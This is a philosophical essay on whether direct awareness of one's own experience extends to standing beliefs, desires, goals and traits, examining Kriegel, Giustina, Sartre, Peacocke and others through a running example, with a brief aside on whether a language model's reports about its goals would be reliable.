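# Whether awareness of one's own experience extends to goals, attitudes and dispositions

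## Passing experiences, standing attitudes, and the awareness of one's own experience

Philosophers use the term self-knowledge to mean knowledge of one's own mental states, such as feelings, thoughts, beliefs and desires. Most think it differs from other knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), the two usual differences are that it is unusually secure and that people gain at least some of it by a method nobody else can use to learn about their mental states. Philosophers call this combination privileged access. Few if any now think people are infallible about all their mental states, so current disputes are about which states people have privileged access to and where that access comes from.

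Suppose a friend asks Marta whether her knee hurts, whether she believes the bank opens on Saturday, whether she wants another child, and whether she is loyal.

Marta might answer all four questions in the same tone of voice, but very different sorts of facts would make her answers true. The pain in her knee is happening now, and when it stops she is no longer in pain. She had her belief about the bank even while she slept last night. Her wish for another child may come with pangs of longing that last seconds, but the wish itself may last years. Her loyalty need not involve anything going on in her at all. It is a matter of what she would do if a friend were in trouble, so she could be loyal even if no friend of hers has ever been in trouble.

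### Occurrent and standing states

The pain is an occurrent state, a mental event under way at a given moment. The belief about the bank and the wish for a child are standing states, which persist even when they are not in consciousness. They are also attitudes, because each is a stance towards a content (believing *that the bank opens on Saturday*). Loyalty is a disposition, which is a tendency to act, think or feel in certain ways under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise.

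It is easy to confuse a disposition with the events that display it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) has a useful pair of sentences. "Leopold is excitable" can be true on an afternoon when Leopold is perfectly relaxed, whereas "Leopold is excited" cannot. Anyone who calls him excitable is committed only to there being conditions under which he would get excited. Another example in the entry is Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. The thought rarely crosses his mind. When it does, he has the belief occurrently, and the rest of the time he has it dispositionally. ("Dispositional belief" and "standing belief" are two names for the same thing.)

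Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and so about how Harry's passing thought relates to his lasting belief. Representationalists think a belief is something like a sentence stored in the mind, so the thought about the ties is the belief itself, retrieved from memory and used. Dispositionalists think that believing something just is having a suitable pattern of tendencies, such as saying so when asked, relying on it in making plans, being surprised if it turns out false, and perhaps feeling confident of it in private. On their view, the thought manifests the belief as a burst of excitement manifests Leopold's excitability, and strictly speaking there may be no occurrent beliefs. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel 2008) suggests that there are none. It discusses people who endorse a claim with complete sincerity every time they think about it, but whose automatic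 reactions and decisions conflict with it. Because of this dispute, it is safer to call Harry's thought a judgement (the event of concluding that something is so) and to leave open how closely it is related to any lasting belief.

Standing beliefs need some sorting too. Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, separates three states that a person can be in when she is not currently thinking about a matter:

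- An explicit dispositional belief. The person once learned or judged that something is so, and the information is now in memory, available for recall. Gertler's example is the belief that Washington, DC is the American capital, which most people who hold it learned long ago and seldom think about.
- An implicit dispositional belief. The person has never considered the matter, but if she did she would quickly assent, without acquiring any new evidence. Most adults believe in this sense that there are no bicycles on the moon.
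- A mere disposition to believe. Somebody sitting near a window is disposed to believe that it is raining, because she has only to look. She does not believe it yet, and it will take new evidence to make her.

Marta has an explicit belief about the bank if she once read the sign on the door and remembers it. She presumably has the implicit belief that the bank does not open at four in the morning. But if she has no idea whether it opens on Saturdays and could check on her phone, she is only disposed to form a belief about it. If she looks up the hours before answering "yes, I believe it does", her answer is true by the time she gives it, but her friend learns nothing from it about what she believed when he asked.

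Gertler takes no position on whether implicit beliefs are really beliefs, and the boundary between having an implicit belief and working out something new is vague. Anyone who knows that there are eight planets will agree at once that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, though they probably haven't stored each of these separately. Someone doing a long sum is working out an answer rather than reporting a belief, but there are cases in between, because how quickly a person can answer is a matter of degree. The terminology is also confusing. Some philosophers use "dispositional" to mean implicit, while social psychologists, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on belief, typically use "implicit" for attitudes, often racist or sexist ones, that conflict with those a person consciously endorses.

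### Wants, goals, values and traits

Desires can also be occurrent or standing. The pang Marta feels when she passes a playground is occurrent. If she wants another child, that standing desire continues while she fills in her tax return. A standing desire consists at least partly in dispositions. For example, someone who wants lemonade is disposed to go to the refrigerator when they believe there is some inside, and to feel happy at the prospect of drinking it.

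A goal is an outcome that a person or system tends to pursue across situations, whereas a current aim is one they pursue only at the moment. Goals are close to desires as action-based theories describe them. On these theories, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire records the objection that judging a thing good can dispose a person to act in the same way, though critics insist that such a judgment is very different from a desire. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes a merely behavioural sense of wanting, in which a person is disposed for whatever reason to try to get a thing, from a more robust sense. If Marta visits a tiresome uncle every Sunday, she wants to go in the behavioural sense but may not want to in the robust sense. A goal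 requires only wanting in the behavioural sense.

Values seem to require more. Somebody who values honesty tends to tell the truth, but we would also expect her to judge honesty good and to feel bad about having lied, and a person can do some of these things without the others. Traits like loyalty seem even further removed from experience, because being loyal is not a matter of taking a stance towards a single proposition. If dispositionalists are right, though, traits and beliefs differ less than they seem to. On their view, believing something is like being extraverted in that it need not consist in any single mental state. Marta's belief about the bank would then be the same general kind of thing as her loyalty, on a much smaller scale.

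### Inner awareness

Many philosophers would say that Marta was dimly aware of the ache in her knee while she was reading a menu, before the friend asked about it. They call this inner awareness, which is a subject's direct awareness of her own conscious experience while it occurs.

Its best-known living defender is the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, who explains it in *What Is Inner Awareness?* by comparison with perception. Someone listening to a saxophone solo at a jazz concert attends to the saxophone but still hears the double bass. Her awareness of the saxophone is focal and her awareness of the bass is peripheral. Kriegel thinks awareness of one's own experience has the same structure. He imagines someone anxiously eating a mango while watching the news. The viewer attends to the screen but is also dimly aware of the mango taste and the anxious feeling. Only the awareness of the news is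 focal, and all of the viewer's inner awareness is peripheral. If the viewer attended inwards, the taste might become focal while the anxiety stayed peripheral, or the other way round.

This gives a neat account of how Marta answers the question about her knee. She shifts her attention to something she was already dimly aware of and does not need to work anything out.

Kriegel argues that we have inner awareness only of phenomenally conscious states. He borrows the term from the philosopher Ned Block, who distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste mango. It is access-conscious when it is available to a range of further mental processes, such as reasoning. An ache is normally both. Marta's belief about the bank is available in something like this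 way whenever she plans her errands, though it is open to question how readily available a state must be to count as access-conscious. But there is nothing it is like for her to hold that belief while she thinks about lunch.

Kriegel also has a theory of what this awareness consists in, the self-representational theory, which Levine sets out in a largely critical review of Kriegel's 2009 book *Subjective Consciousness*. When someone looks at a ripe tomato, her experience has a qualitative character, the reddish way things look to her, and a subjective character, the fact that there is anything it is like *for her*. Kriegel takes subjective character to consist in her being aware of the experience, and being aware of something to consist in representing it. Higher-order theorists such as David Rosenthal agree, but they hold that a separate thought represents the experience, whereas Kriegel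 holds that the experience represents both the tomato and itself, and that representing itself is what makes it conscious. He adds three conditions to rule out trivial cases. The state must represent itself in particular ("this very mental state"), not merely as one of "all the mental states I'm now occupying"; it must do so in the first-person way that the word "I" makes possible; and its power to represent must be its own, unlike that of printed words, which comes from minds. His main reason for positing a single state is that the awareness seems to be a felt part of the experience and so must itself be conscious. If the awareness were in a second state, that state would need a third to make it conscious, and so on without end.

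Levine doubts that one state can represent both something else and itself. On causal accounts of representation, a state represents what causes it, and a state does not cause itself. Kriegel therefore divides the state into two parts. One part represents the other directly and the whole indirectly, much as a picture of the front of a house is a picture of the house. Levine replies that calling two states one state does not make them one. A person can reject Kriegel's theory for these reasons and still accept that inner awareness exists.

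Philosophers also disagree about how common this awareness is. Kriegel believes that every conscious experience involves it, though he acknowledges that others think only some do, or none. His view depends heavily on the peripheral form of awareness, because people spend most of the day attending to the world and not to their own minds.

In *Representationalism, peripheral awareness, and the transparency of experience*, Gennaro (2007) rejects that form. He accepts that a person attending to one of her mental states may be dimly aware of another, and that a daydreamer may be dimly aware of the lecture around her. But he denies that someone attending to the world ever has a conscious peripheral awareness of her own experience. He thinks she has an unconscious thought about it instead, as in Rosenthal's theory. He says he finds no conscious awareness of this kind in himself when he is attending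 to a play or building a bookcase. To explain why others think they find it, he discusses Kriegel's example, in which readers suppose that they suddenly hear a distant bagpipe and are implicitly aware of the hearing as their own. Gennaro replies that anyone who tries this has begun to introspect, and is no longer in the outward-looking state that the example was about.

That diagnosis is good, but it supports less than Gennaro wants. If looking inwards changes what is there, then it cannot show whether the awareness was present beforehand. The dispute also makes less difference to Marta's case than one might expect. Once her friend mentions the knee, she attends to it, and both sides agree that she is then consciously aware of the pain. They disagree about whether she was consciously aware of it in the minute before.

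Gennaro's examples raise a different problem. He says that a person deciding what she thinks about the death penalty can notice, by introspection, her belief in equal justice under the law. That belief is a very clear case of a standing attitude. Is she aware of the belief itself, or only of a passing thought that expresses it?

### How much self-knowledge the awareness could secure

Knowledge is inferential when a person draws it as a conclusion from evidence, and non-inferential otherwise. Someone who sees a wet pavement and concludes that it rained has inferential knowledge of the rain. Marta does not conclude from her limp that her knee hurts, although her friend might. She may well infer that she is loyal from what she did when her sister lost her job, and her sister could infer it from the same facts. She would probably say that she just knows about the bank and the child, but that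 does not settle how she knows. Inference is also compatible with privileged access, since Marta could be reasoning from thoughts and feelings that nobody else can observe. Several philosophers think that much self-knowledge works this way.

People who believe in inner awareness often hold that it makes introspection trustworthy. Even if they are right about the knee, it is unclear how much else inner awareness covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge points out that, among the main theories, those built on direct acquaintance with one's mental states mainly aim to explain how people know what they are currently experiencing, while others deal only with attitudes such as beliefs and intentions. So a theory could be entirely correct about aches and have no bearing on anything Marta believes or wants.

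This would leave out a great deal. Gertler observes that occurrent beliefs are a tiny fraction of what anyone believes at a given time, and she thinks dispositional beliefs are arguably the paradigm cases. The encyclopedia's example of a mistake about oneself also concerns a lasting attitude. Kate trusts her mother, but she believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother. She could make that mistake while knowing perfectly well how she felt at every moment of the session.

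Marta's doctor needs to know about her knee, but her husband and her business partner care more about what she wants and whether she will stick by them. Learning that she reports her own aches very accurately would not reassure them much. Something similar could hold for machines. According to the Open Encyclopedia's entry, large language models might count as believers on a wider range of theories than philosophers once thought possible for artificial systems. If some of a model's passing states did represent themselves, that would still leave open whether its reports about its goals were any more reliable as a result.

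## Why inner awareness is said to stop at conscious experiences

Kriegel thinks Marta can be directly aware of the ache in her knee, but not of her belief about the bank while she is thinking about lunch. In his view, an unconscious state is the wrong kind of thing for anyone to be directly aware of, not just something people happen to overlook. A belief is unconscious in this sense whenever it is not on Marta's mind, even if it isn't repressed and she could state it the moment someone asked her.

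### The argument from powers

Hearing is always of sounds, or perhaps of things that make sounds. Kriegel proposes that inner awareness is, in the same way, always of conscious experiences. His reasons for leaving everything else out come to this:

1. Inner awareness is of something inner, which excludes trees and banks.
2. Nobody is directly aware of an unconscious mental state. People infer that they have one, from their behaviour or from its conscious symptoms.
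3. When people perceive an object, they are directly aware of its occurrent qualities. They are not directly aware of powers it isn't exercising, and have to establish those by thinking.
4. The mind is no different. People are directly aware of what their mental states are like, but not of what those states could do.
5. Being available for reasoning and planning is a power. Being like something for the subject is not, because it concerns what is going on at the time. So the states that people have inner awareness of must be conscious in the phenomenal sense.

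Someone looking at a pinch of salt can see that it is white and grainy. The salt would also dissolve in water, but she can't see that while it sits on the table. Similarly, Marta feels how sharp her ache is, but she doesn't feel its power to keep her awake tonight.

Kriegel brings in powers only to show that phenomenal consciousness matters here and access consciousness does not. But the point applies more obviously to states like loyalty and belief. An ache is an episode that has powers, whereas Marta's loyalty seems to be only a power, and her belief about the bank is a bundle of powers if dispositionalists are right. If nobody can be directly aware of an unexercised power, a state made up only of unexercised powers contains nothing she can be directly aware of.

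The claim about inference is less secure. Kriegel's example of a conscious symptom is Krista Lawlor's case of a mother who, while folding her son's outgrown clothes, learns from her thoughts and feelings that she wants another child. He allows that there may be other bases for such inferences. But when a friend asks Marta whether she believes the bank opens on Saturday, Marta doesn't seem to consult her behaviour or her symptoms. If she isn't directly aware of the belief, she must know about it in some other way, but that way need not be inference. This doesn't undermine the limit on inner awareness, which requires only that we lack direct awareness of such states.

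A more serious worry is that the limit might be true by definition. Kriegel also believes that inner awareness of a state is what makes it conscious. If so, any state a person had inner awareness of would be conscious, and it would be uninformative to add that people have inner awareness only of conscious states. He answers in a note that describing what appears to inner awareness and identifying the part of the world it targets are different tasks. For the second, he offers roughly "whatever kinds of state would become conscious experiences if one had inner awareness of them". This is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but it doesn't by itself exclude standing beliefs. The case for excluding them must therefore rest mainly on the comparison with perceived powers.

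Kriegel reasons similarly about the self. David Hume reported that when he looked into himself, he found only experiences, never a self that was having them. Kriegel is inclined to agree, because he thinks people observe the qualities of things and not whatever may underlie them. So Marta would have no inner awareness of her loyalty or of the self that is loyal.

### Occurring now, in me

Kriegel includes the self in how inner awareness represents experiences. He distinguishes what a mental state represents from how it represents it. Someone who believes the bus is late represents this as true, and someone who wants the bus to be late represents the same thing as good. He proposes that inner awareness represents an experience as occurring now in me.

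Kriegel argues for this in two steps. Suppose he has the impression that he is feeling irritable, when he is actually frustrated and anxious. The impression would still be incorrect if he had felt irritable in exactly that way a year ago, or if somebody else were feeling irritable now. So whether it is correct depends partly on when the feeling occurs and whose it is. Yet he isn't aware of either of these. Irritability has a feel, but there is no additional feel of its happening now, and, if Hume was right, he cannot find a self either. Kriegel assumes that what a state represents and how it represents it together determine what would make it correct. So if "now" and "in me" are not part of what the impression represents, they must be part of how it represents the feeling.

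Some philosophers think the present has a subtle feel of its own. Kriegel finds this credible but doubts it. He replies that even if they are right, the present bears on whether every case of inner awareness is correct, whereas something people are only sometimes aware of would be missing from other cases. The analysis also separates inner awareness from memory, because when he recalls seeing a panda at the zoo last summer, he represents the seeing as past.

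A standing state can be "now" and "in me" without "occurring". Marta still wants another child while she is asleep, but her wanting one does not consist in anything taking place in her at the time. A pang of longing when she is awake would not remove the obstacle. Her impression of the pang is correct as long as she is having one, but whether she has a lasting wish also depends on how she would feel and what she would do in other circumstances. A pang could feel the same to a woman who has wanted a child for years and to a woman in a passing mood.

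This shows that inner awareness, as Kriegel describes it, is not awareness of standing states. It is weaker evidence that people have no direct awareness of standing states at all, because he built the description from examples like irritability and the taste of mango, which it would be expected to fit. Someone who believed in direct awareness of lasting wishes could say that this awareness represents the wishes as *holding* now in me, and that Kriegel has described only one of two related kinds of awareness. To rule this out, he would have to return to the argument from powers.

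### Introspecting a thing and introspecting a fact

Kriegel has also used inner awareness to defend introspection against its critics. *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, which he wrote with the philosopher Anna Giustina, defends only phenomenal beliefs, meaning beliefs about what one's own current conscious states are like. The defence does not cover a person's beliefs about her nonconscious states. The paper's example of a nonconscious state is the dispositional belief that 13.9 is greater than 11.34, which most people who can read decimals presumably have, though very few have ever thought about it. A person's belief that she has this dispositional belief is therefore not covered.

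They exclude beliefs about past experiences (such as the belief that yesterday's orange juice was pleasant) and about other people's experiences. They also exclude beliefs about features of a present experience other than what it is like, such as the belief that it is occurring exactly a year after the Pope abdicated. This last exclusion applies to Marta if she thinks the pang she is having comes from a wish she has had for years. The pang is conscious, but its origin is not part of what it is like, so the defence does not cover her belief.

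For the experiences they do cover, Giustina and Kriegel adapt the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between seeing a green tree and seeing *that* the tree is green. Seeing that something is so requires concepts, has a proposition as its content, and can be put directly into words. Merely perceiving a thing requires none of this, so a cat can smell burning toast without having the concept of toast.

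A person introspects a thing when she attends to her hunger, and a fact when she notices that she is hungry. Fact-introspection involves classifying the experience, but thing-introspection is possible even when a person lacks the concepts to do that, as when she smells durian for the first time.

Giustina and Kriegel consider thing-introspection more reliable than fact-introspection. Critics such as Schwitzgebel point out that people struggle to answer even basic questions about a current emotion, such as whether it has a location or how much of it is bodily. Giustina and Kriegel reply that answering such questions takes fact-introspection, so the mistake may lie in how people classify the experience. For example, a dental patient with an anaesthetised tooth might take the pressure of the drill for a dull pain and then correct himself, without any change in how the drilling feels. They challenge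 critics to find an error that is more plausibly due to thing-introspection than to a misapplied concept. They conclude that thing-introspection is highly reliable, meaning that when beliefs based on it are false, the error usually has another source. They accept that fact-introspection can go wrong but expect it to be reliable on the whole.

Passing this challenge is weaker evidence than it seems, because critics can cite only errors that someone has expressed in a judgement. Every judgement applies a concept, so the error can nearly always be attributed to a concept.

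Giustina and Kriegel suggest that thing-introspection may be infallible. This is conditional on a version of the self-representational theory, which they adopt without argument. On this version, an experience has a reddish character *because* it represents itself as having one, and introspecting the experience is only a shift of attention. They imagine someone who gives 80% of her attention to a sunset and 20% to her seeing of it, and then reverses the proportions. The same self-representation is present throughout, and because it determines what the experience is like, it can't be wrong about that. They do not regard this infallibility as a special cognitive achievement, as it would be for a faculty that tracked an independent set of facts without ever making a mistake.

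If this is where the guarantee comes from, it would not extend to Marta's wish for another child, because representing herself as having wanted one for years does not make it true that she has. Even for experiences, the guarantee is limited. When Marta tells her friend "My knee hurts," she applies a concept to the ache, so her statement is not infallible.

### A limit built into self-representation

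The self-representational theory leads to the same limit by a different argument. In *Varieties of Self-Apprehension*, Giustina traces the idea that a person must be aware of a state for it to be conscious back to Aristotle, and says it arguably owes its prominence today to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano's endorsement. Brentano thought that when someone hears a sound, she needs no second mental act to be aware of hearing it. The one act of hearing makes her aware of both the sound, which is its primary object, and the hearing itself, which is its secondary object.

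On the self-representational view, as Giustina and Kriegel express it, the state that constitutes a person's awareness of her experience is the experience itself, so she is aware of it simply by having it.

Now suppose that M = E, and that being aware of something in this way is an episode. Then people can be aware in this way only of states that are episodes. A disposition that is not manifesting involves no episode. While Marta is thinking about lunch, her loyalty is not something going on in her, so nothing could make her aware of it in this way.

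When Marta's loyalty to her sister does manifest, on this theory she is aware of that one manifestation but not of the loyalty itself. Suppose her sister rings in tears and Marta feels a rush of protectiveness. The rush is an episode, so it can represent itself. But the theory requires it to represent itself in particular, and the rush is not the loyalty, since someone who will lose interest in her sister's troubles by the weekend could feel the same rush.

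Closer attention would not obviously help either. Giustina argues that a person's dim awareness of an experience already takes in the maximum amount of information about what it is like, and that attending to the experience makes this information available for use. On that view, if Marta attends closely to a pang of longing, she gets better access to what the pang is like, which does not include how long she has wanted a child.

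The structural argument depends on the theory it starts from. The higher-order theory allows a separate thought to be about a standing belief, so a higher-order theorist would need another reason to accept the limit. Levine's doubts about whether one state can represent both itself and something else would also count against the structural argument. They don't affect the argument from powers, because there Kriegel assumes only that inner awareness exists.

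### Sartre on revulsion and hatred

Sartre (1937) draws a similar boundary in *The Transcendence of the Ego*. He describes seeing a man called Peter and feeling violent revulsion and anger. Sartre says he can't be mistaken that he feels this revulsion now, but the revulsion is not hatred. He has hated Peter for a long time and thinks he always will, so if he described only what he feels now, he would not be describing hatred.

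Sartre's main reason is that he goes on hating Peter while he is absorbed in other things and nothing in his consciousness reveals it. Hatred can therefore exist without seeming any way at all, whereas Sartre thinks there is no difference between how consciousness seems and how it is. He compares hatred to an inkwell, which a person sees from one side at a time but takes to have other sides. Each bout of revulsion likewise shows him one side of his hatred. The revulsion is certain, but "it is and will always remain doubtful whether I hate him".

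Sartre supports this with the case of a man who shouts "I hate you" and then takes it back, explaining that he was only angry. The same feeling lay behind both remarks, but in the first the man claimed more than he knew. Sartre warns against two opposite mistakes. One is to conclude that introspection is generally deceptive because people are often wrong about whom they love and hate. The other is to treat hatred as equally certain because we can't doubt our revulsion while we feel it. It would be the second mistake to infer that Marta must be right about what she wants because she is so accurate about her aches.

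Kriegel says people infer their unconscious states, whereas Sartre says he grasps his hatred *through* the revulsion he feels. Sartre considers the hatred a real object and denies that it is a mere hypothesis. He can therefore be aware of it in reflection, though not with certainty.

Sartre probably overstates the contrast between revulsion and hatred. Somebody can hate a colleague for a year and then stop, so hatred has to outlast the moment but need not involve an expectation that it will last for ever. More importantly, "revulsion" is a concept, and by Giustina and Kriegel's standards a person who judges that she feels revulsion could be misclassifying fear. Her judgement is therefore less than certain, but it is still much safer than a judgement that she hates someone, because she is claiming much less.

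Sartre also distinguishes hatred from a rancorous temperament. The temperament is a disposition, which he calls a potentiality, and it becomes actual in particular hatreds. Hatred, he thinks, is already actual, even when no feeling reveals it. He is equally cautious about our knowledge of both, and says it may seem clear to him that he is prone to anger or jealousy and he may still be wrong. But if he is right that hatred is not a mere potentiality, an argument about unexercised powers may not apply to it.

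### Fragile glasses and stored beliefs

That argument depends on the claim that people can't perceive unexercised powers, but ordinary experience seems to count against this claim. Someone who takes a wine glass down from a shelf seems to see that it is fragile, and she handles it carefully. Feeling a sponge give when squeezed is not a counterexample, because the sponge is exercising its power at the time.

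A defender of Kriegel could say that a good plastic copy of a fragile object would look exactly the same, so a person looking at the original must see only its thinness and shine and supply the fragility from past experience. But the same reasoning would wrongly imply that nobody ever sees a tomato, since a wax one can look exactly like a real one. Kriegel himself says only that people "arguably" can't introspect the powers of their mental states, and the claim needs some hedge like that.

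It would be better to grant that people see fragility and ask how. They see it through the glass's thinness and shine, and they are mistaken when the glass is toughened. Perhaps Marta is similarly aware of her wish through her pang, and is mistaken when the pang is only a mood. This view would be close to Sartre's, and Kriegel would have to give up the claim that nobody is ever directly aware of a mental power. But Marta's awareness of the wish would still be less secure than her awareness of the pang, which is what matters in deciding how far to trust what she says about herself.

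One might also question whether inner awareness should resemble perception in this respect. A person can hallucinate a butterfly where there is nothing, but Giustina and Kriegel think thing-introspection never fails like that. They explain this by saying that an experience is not independent of the awareness of it. Marta's wish can persist for years without her being aware of it, so their explanation does not rule out this kind of error about the wish.

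Another objection concerns what underlies a power. A glass is fragile because of how its molecules are bonded, and they are bonded that way all the time. Presumably something in Marta's brain also underlies her belief about the bank all the time. Philosophers call such an underlying state the categorical basis of a disposition, meaning how the thing actually is rather than what it would do. If representationalists are right, the belief is a stored representation and therefore categorical. It has powers but is not itself a power, so the argument from powers would not apply to it.

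Kriegel describes phenomenal consciousness as both "occurrent" and "categorical", but a state can be categorical without being occurrent. A stored representation exists now, like a page in a closed book, even though it isn't something that is happening. Existing now isn't enough for perception either, since nobody sees the molecular bonds in the glass with the naked eye. So the best reply is that people lack inner awareness of a stored belief because there is nothing it is like to have it, whether or not it is a power. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the premise that nobody is directly aware of an unconscious state, which looked close to a definition. Marta can't easily check that premise for herself, because she can't look for the belief without calling it to mind.

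The structural argument also has a gap, because it assumes that awareness of this kind is always an episode. Suppose Marta has stored the belief "this very belief is one I got from my grandmother". The belief represents itself specifically and in the first person, and unlike printed words, it doesn't get its meaning from other minds. So it seems to meet all three conditions Kriegel uses to exclude trivial cases of self-representation. Marta still has the belief when she is asleep, so if meeting the conditions made a state conscious, she would be conscious of this belief all night.

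Kriegel could say that stored states do not represent anything and are only disposed to produce thoughts that do. This would deal with the case, but representationalists about belief would not accept it. A better reply is to accept that the belief represents itself but deny that this amounts to awareness. Marta has also stored the information that her passport is in the desk drawer, and nobody would say that she is aware of her passport while she sleeps. It is hard to see why a stored representation should amount to awareness just because it represents itself. Giustina raises a related doubt about Rosenthal's theory, which is that it is not obvious how an unconscious thought could constitute awareness of an experience. Rosenthal would disagree, because his theory relies on such thoughts.

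This reply keeps standing states outside inner awareness, but it creates a difficulty for the self-representational theory. If Marta's belief about her grandmother can represent itself without her being aware of it, then representing itself is not enough to make a state conscious. The theory's defenders could add that the state must also be occurring. But unconscious processes also occur, so the defenders would have to say whether such a process could represent itself and, if so, what else it would need for anyone to be aware of it.

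## Whether conscious judgements and felt desires reveal lasting beliefs and wants

Even if standing states lie outside inner awareness, they seem to enter it from time to time. While planning her errands, Marta thinks that the bank opens on Saturday, and she feels a pang of longing when she passes a playground. If the thought is her lasting belief made conscious, and the pang is her lasting wish made conscious, then she is directly aware of both attitudes for a few seconds at a time. That might be all the awareness she needs, since she can usually recall the thought when a friend asks.

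Marta's conscious judgements and felt desires may reveal her lasting beliefs and wants. This depends on whether judging and wanting have a feel of their own, and on whether a conscious judgement or felt desire is the same thing as the lasting attitude. If it isn't, Marta needs a way to get from one to the other, and it matters whether she does so by inference.

### What it is like to judge

Pains and tastes feel like something, but it is less certain that thoughts do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Pitt (2004) argues that they do. People seem to know directly and very securely what they are thinking, and Pitt believes the best explanation is that they are acquainted with experiential properties that thoughts have of their own. Others, including Terence Horgan and John Tienson (2002), argue that conscious attitudes such as judgements and desires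 also have distinctive feels. If so, judging that it will rain would feel different from wishing for rain.

Peter Carruthers thinks only sensory states are conscious. The Brains Blog's *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* outlines his view that what people call a conscious thought is an image in working memory, usually of an utterance. When "the bank opens on Saturday" runs through Marta's head, she is conscious of the words and works out what she believes by interpreting them, quickly and fallibly. The words affect her behaviour only by prompting unconscious beliefs and desires. On this view, all belief is therefore unconscious, and inner awareness reaches only sensory states.

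Pitt's evidence doesn't settle this. Marta seems to know directly what she is thinking, but she also seems to hear directly what her friend means, and that presumably takes much interpretation. If interpretation is fast enough, nobody notices doing it. Pitt could reply that Marta is more secure about her own thoughts than about her friend's remarks. Carruthers could say that this is because she knows so much more about the context of her own thoughts.

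Even if Pitt is right, he has explained only how Marta knows *what* she is thinking, not how she knows whether she is judging it, hoping it or merely considering it. Annalisa Coliva (2008) argues that people do not learn this from experience. Her example is the thought "things will look up", which could be a judgement or a wish. Conor McHugh (2012) replies that judging has a characteristic feel, which is present whenever ordinary self-knowledge is possible. This claim is hard to test, because he can dismiss any case without that feel as one where ordinary self-knowledge isn't possible.

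Gregory (2024), in *Speaking Sense*, relies on the more modest claim that asserting something sincerely feels different from asserting it insincerely. Anyone who has given an insincere compliment will probably agree. Gregory doesn't think the difference is sensory, so Carruthers would have to explain it away. But Marta could learn from a feeling of sincerity only that she means what she is saying now. She could mean it just as much if she were going to change her mind within hours.

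### Whether the judgement is the belief

Some defences of introspection depend on the existence of occurrent beliefs. Horgan and Kriegel (2007) claimed that a narrow class of beliefs about one's present experience cannot be false. A person can misclassify a sensation, as the dental patient with the drill does, but on their view he can't be wrong in believing that it feels like *this*, provided the belief doesn't compare the feeling with others. Such a belief has to occur at roughly the same time as the feeling, so it must be occurrent.

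In *The Limited Phenomenal Infallibility thesis*, Stratman (2022) argues that nobody has occurrent beliefs. Stratman distinguishes enduring from perduring. Something endures if it is wholly present at every moment of its existence, as a person's height is. Something perdures if it has earlier and later parts, as a song does. Stratman maintains that a genuine belief must be able to endure. What people call an occurrent belief is only an episode of calling some content to mind and affirming it. Such an episode is an event that unfolds in stages, so it cannot endure and is not a belief.

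A belief must be able to last because, as Stratman points out, beliefs explain what people do over time. If Marta's belief about the bank could not outlast the moment, she would have to form it again whenever she planned an errand. Knowledge can also survive sleep, so if knowing something and believing it are the same mental state, belief must be able to survive sleep.

Pitt (2016) objects that somebody might accept a thought, act on it and immediately forget it, and he sees no reason to deny that they briefly believed it. Stratman replies that a belief only has to be *able* to endure, and one that vanishes after a second may still have that ability.

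Jorba (2015) challenges the distinction, arguing that anything that lasts has earlier and later stretches, and that a person hearing one held note may notice no change from start to finish. Stratman answers that the distinction concerns how episodes appear to the person having them, and that even hearing a held note involves constant renewal. This reply preserves the distinction but weakens the argument, because the original question was whether a judgement is a belief, and how judgements appear to the person making them may not settle what they are.

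Tim Crane (2013), whom Stratman quotes with approval, argues more simply that an occurrent belief cannot be the same thing as a dispositional one, just as a vase's breaking cannot be the same thing as its fragility. Marta believes all week that the bank opens on Saturday, and on Friday afternoon she thinks that it does. Her thought and her belief have the same content, but Crane thinks it is essential to belief that it can persist, so in his view only the thought is ever conscious.

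This is convincing if beliefs are dispositions, but not if they are stored representations, because then it seems natural to say that Marta's belief itself becomes conscious on Friday. Silins doubts this in *Judgment as a Guide to Belief*, arguing that beliefs often cause judgements and that a cause must be distinct from its effect. Stratman adds that a state can't turn into an event. Neither objection seems decisive. A stored belief could remain a state and be conscious only some of the time, just as a lamp does not turn into an event when someone switches it on. The belief could also help to make itself conscious, as a man can wake himself by snoring.

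If this is what happens, Marta would be aware of her belief on Friday afternoon, but only in the way that she might see her new neighbour on a train without seeing *that* he is her neighbour. As with the pang, she doesn't experience how long she has had the belief, and someone who had just guessed the opening hours could have an experience exactly like hers. So even if the judgement is the belief, being aware of it wouldn't tell Marta that she has a lasting belief.

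### Judgement as a reason to ascribe a belief

Christopher Peacocke (1999) argues that someone who consciously judges that it is snowing thereby has a reason to think that she believes it, with everything that belief involves, such as a readiness to put on boots before going out. His argument does not require the judgement to be the belief, and she does not have to notice the judgement or reason from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to an itch, which can give a person a reason to scratch without any separate awareness of the itch. Peacocke thinks it is rational to move from making the judgement to thinking that one has the belief, because making a judgement "is the fundamental way to form a belief".

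Kriegel could accept Peacocke's proposal and still give inner awareness a part in it. On Peacocke's account, the judgement itself provides the justification, which seems to leave no role for awareness of the judgement. But Peacocke requires the judgement to be conscious, and for Kriegel that means the person is at least dimly aware of it.

Silins defends a similar view in more exact terms. He argues that a conscious judgement gives a person immediate but fallible justification to believe that she has the matching standing belief. The justification is immediate because it does not rely on justification for any other belief. It is fallible because she could make the judgement without having the standing belief.

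Silins argues for this from Moore's paradox. Suppose Marta judges, "The bank opens on Saturday, and I don't believe that it does." Both halves could be true, yet the judgement is normally irrational. Silins explains that judging that the bank opens on Saturday gives Marta justification to believe that she believes it, and the second half denies that she does.

The explanation is good, but it supports only part of his thesis, because Marta would be just as irrational if her justification came from an inference. Gwynne (2020) holds that it does. On this view, the experience of judging that p gives a person the premise "I judge that p", from which she can infer that she believes p. Silins has a separate argument against such accounts, which is that someone who has the concept of belief but not yet the concept of judgement can still tell what she believes, so she can't be relying on a premise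 about her judgements.

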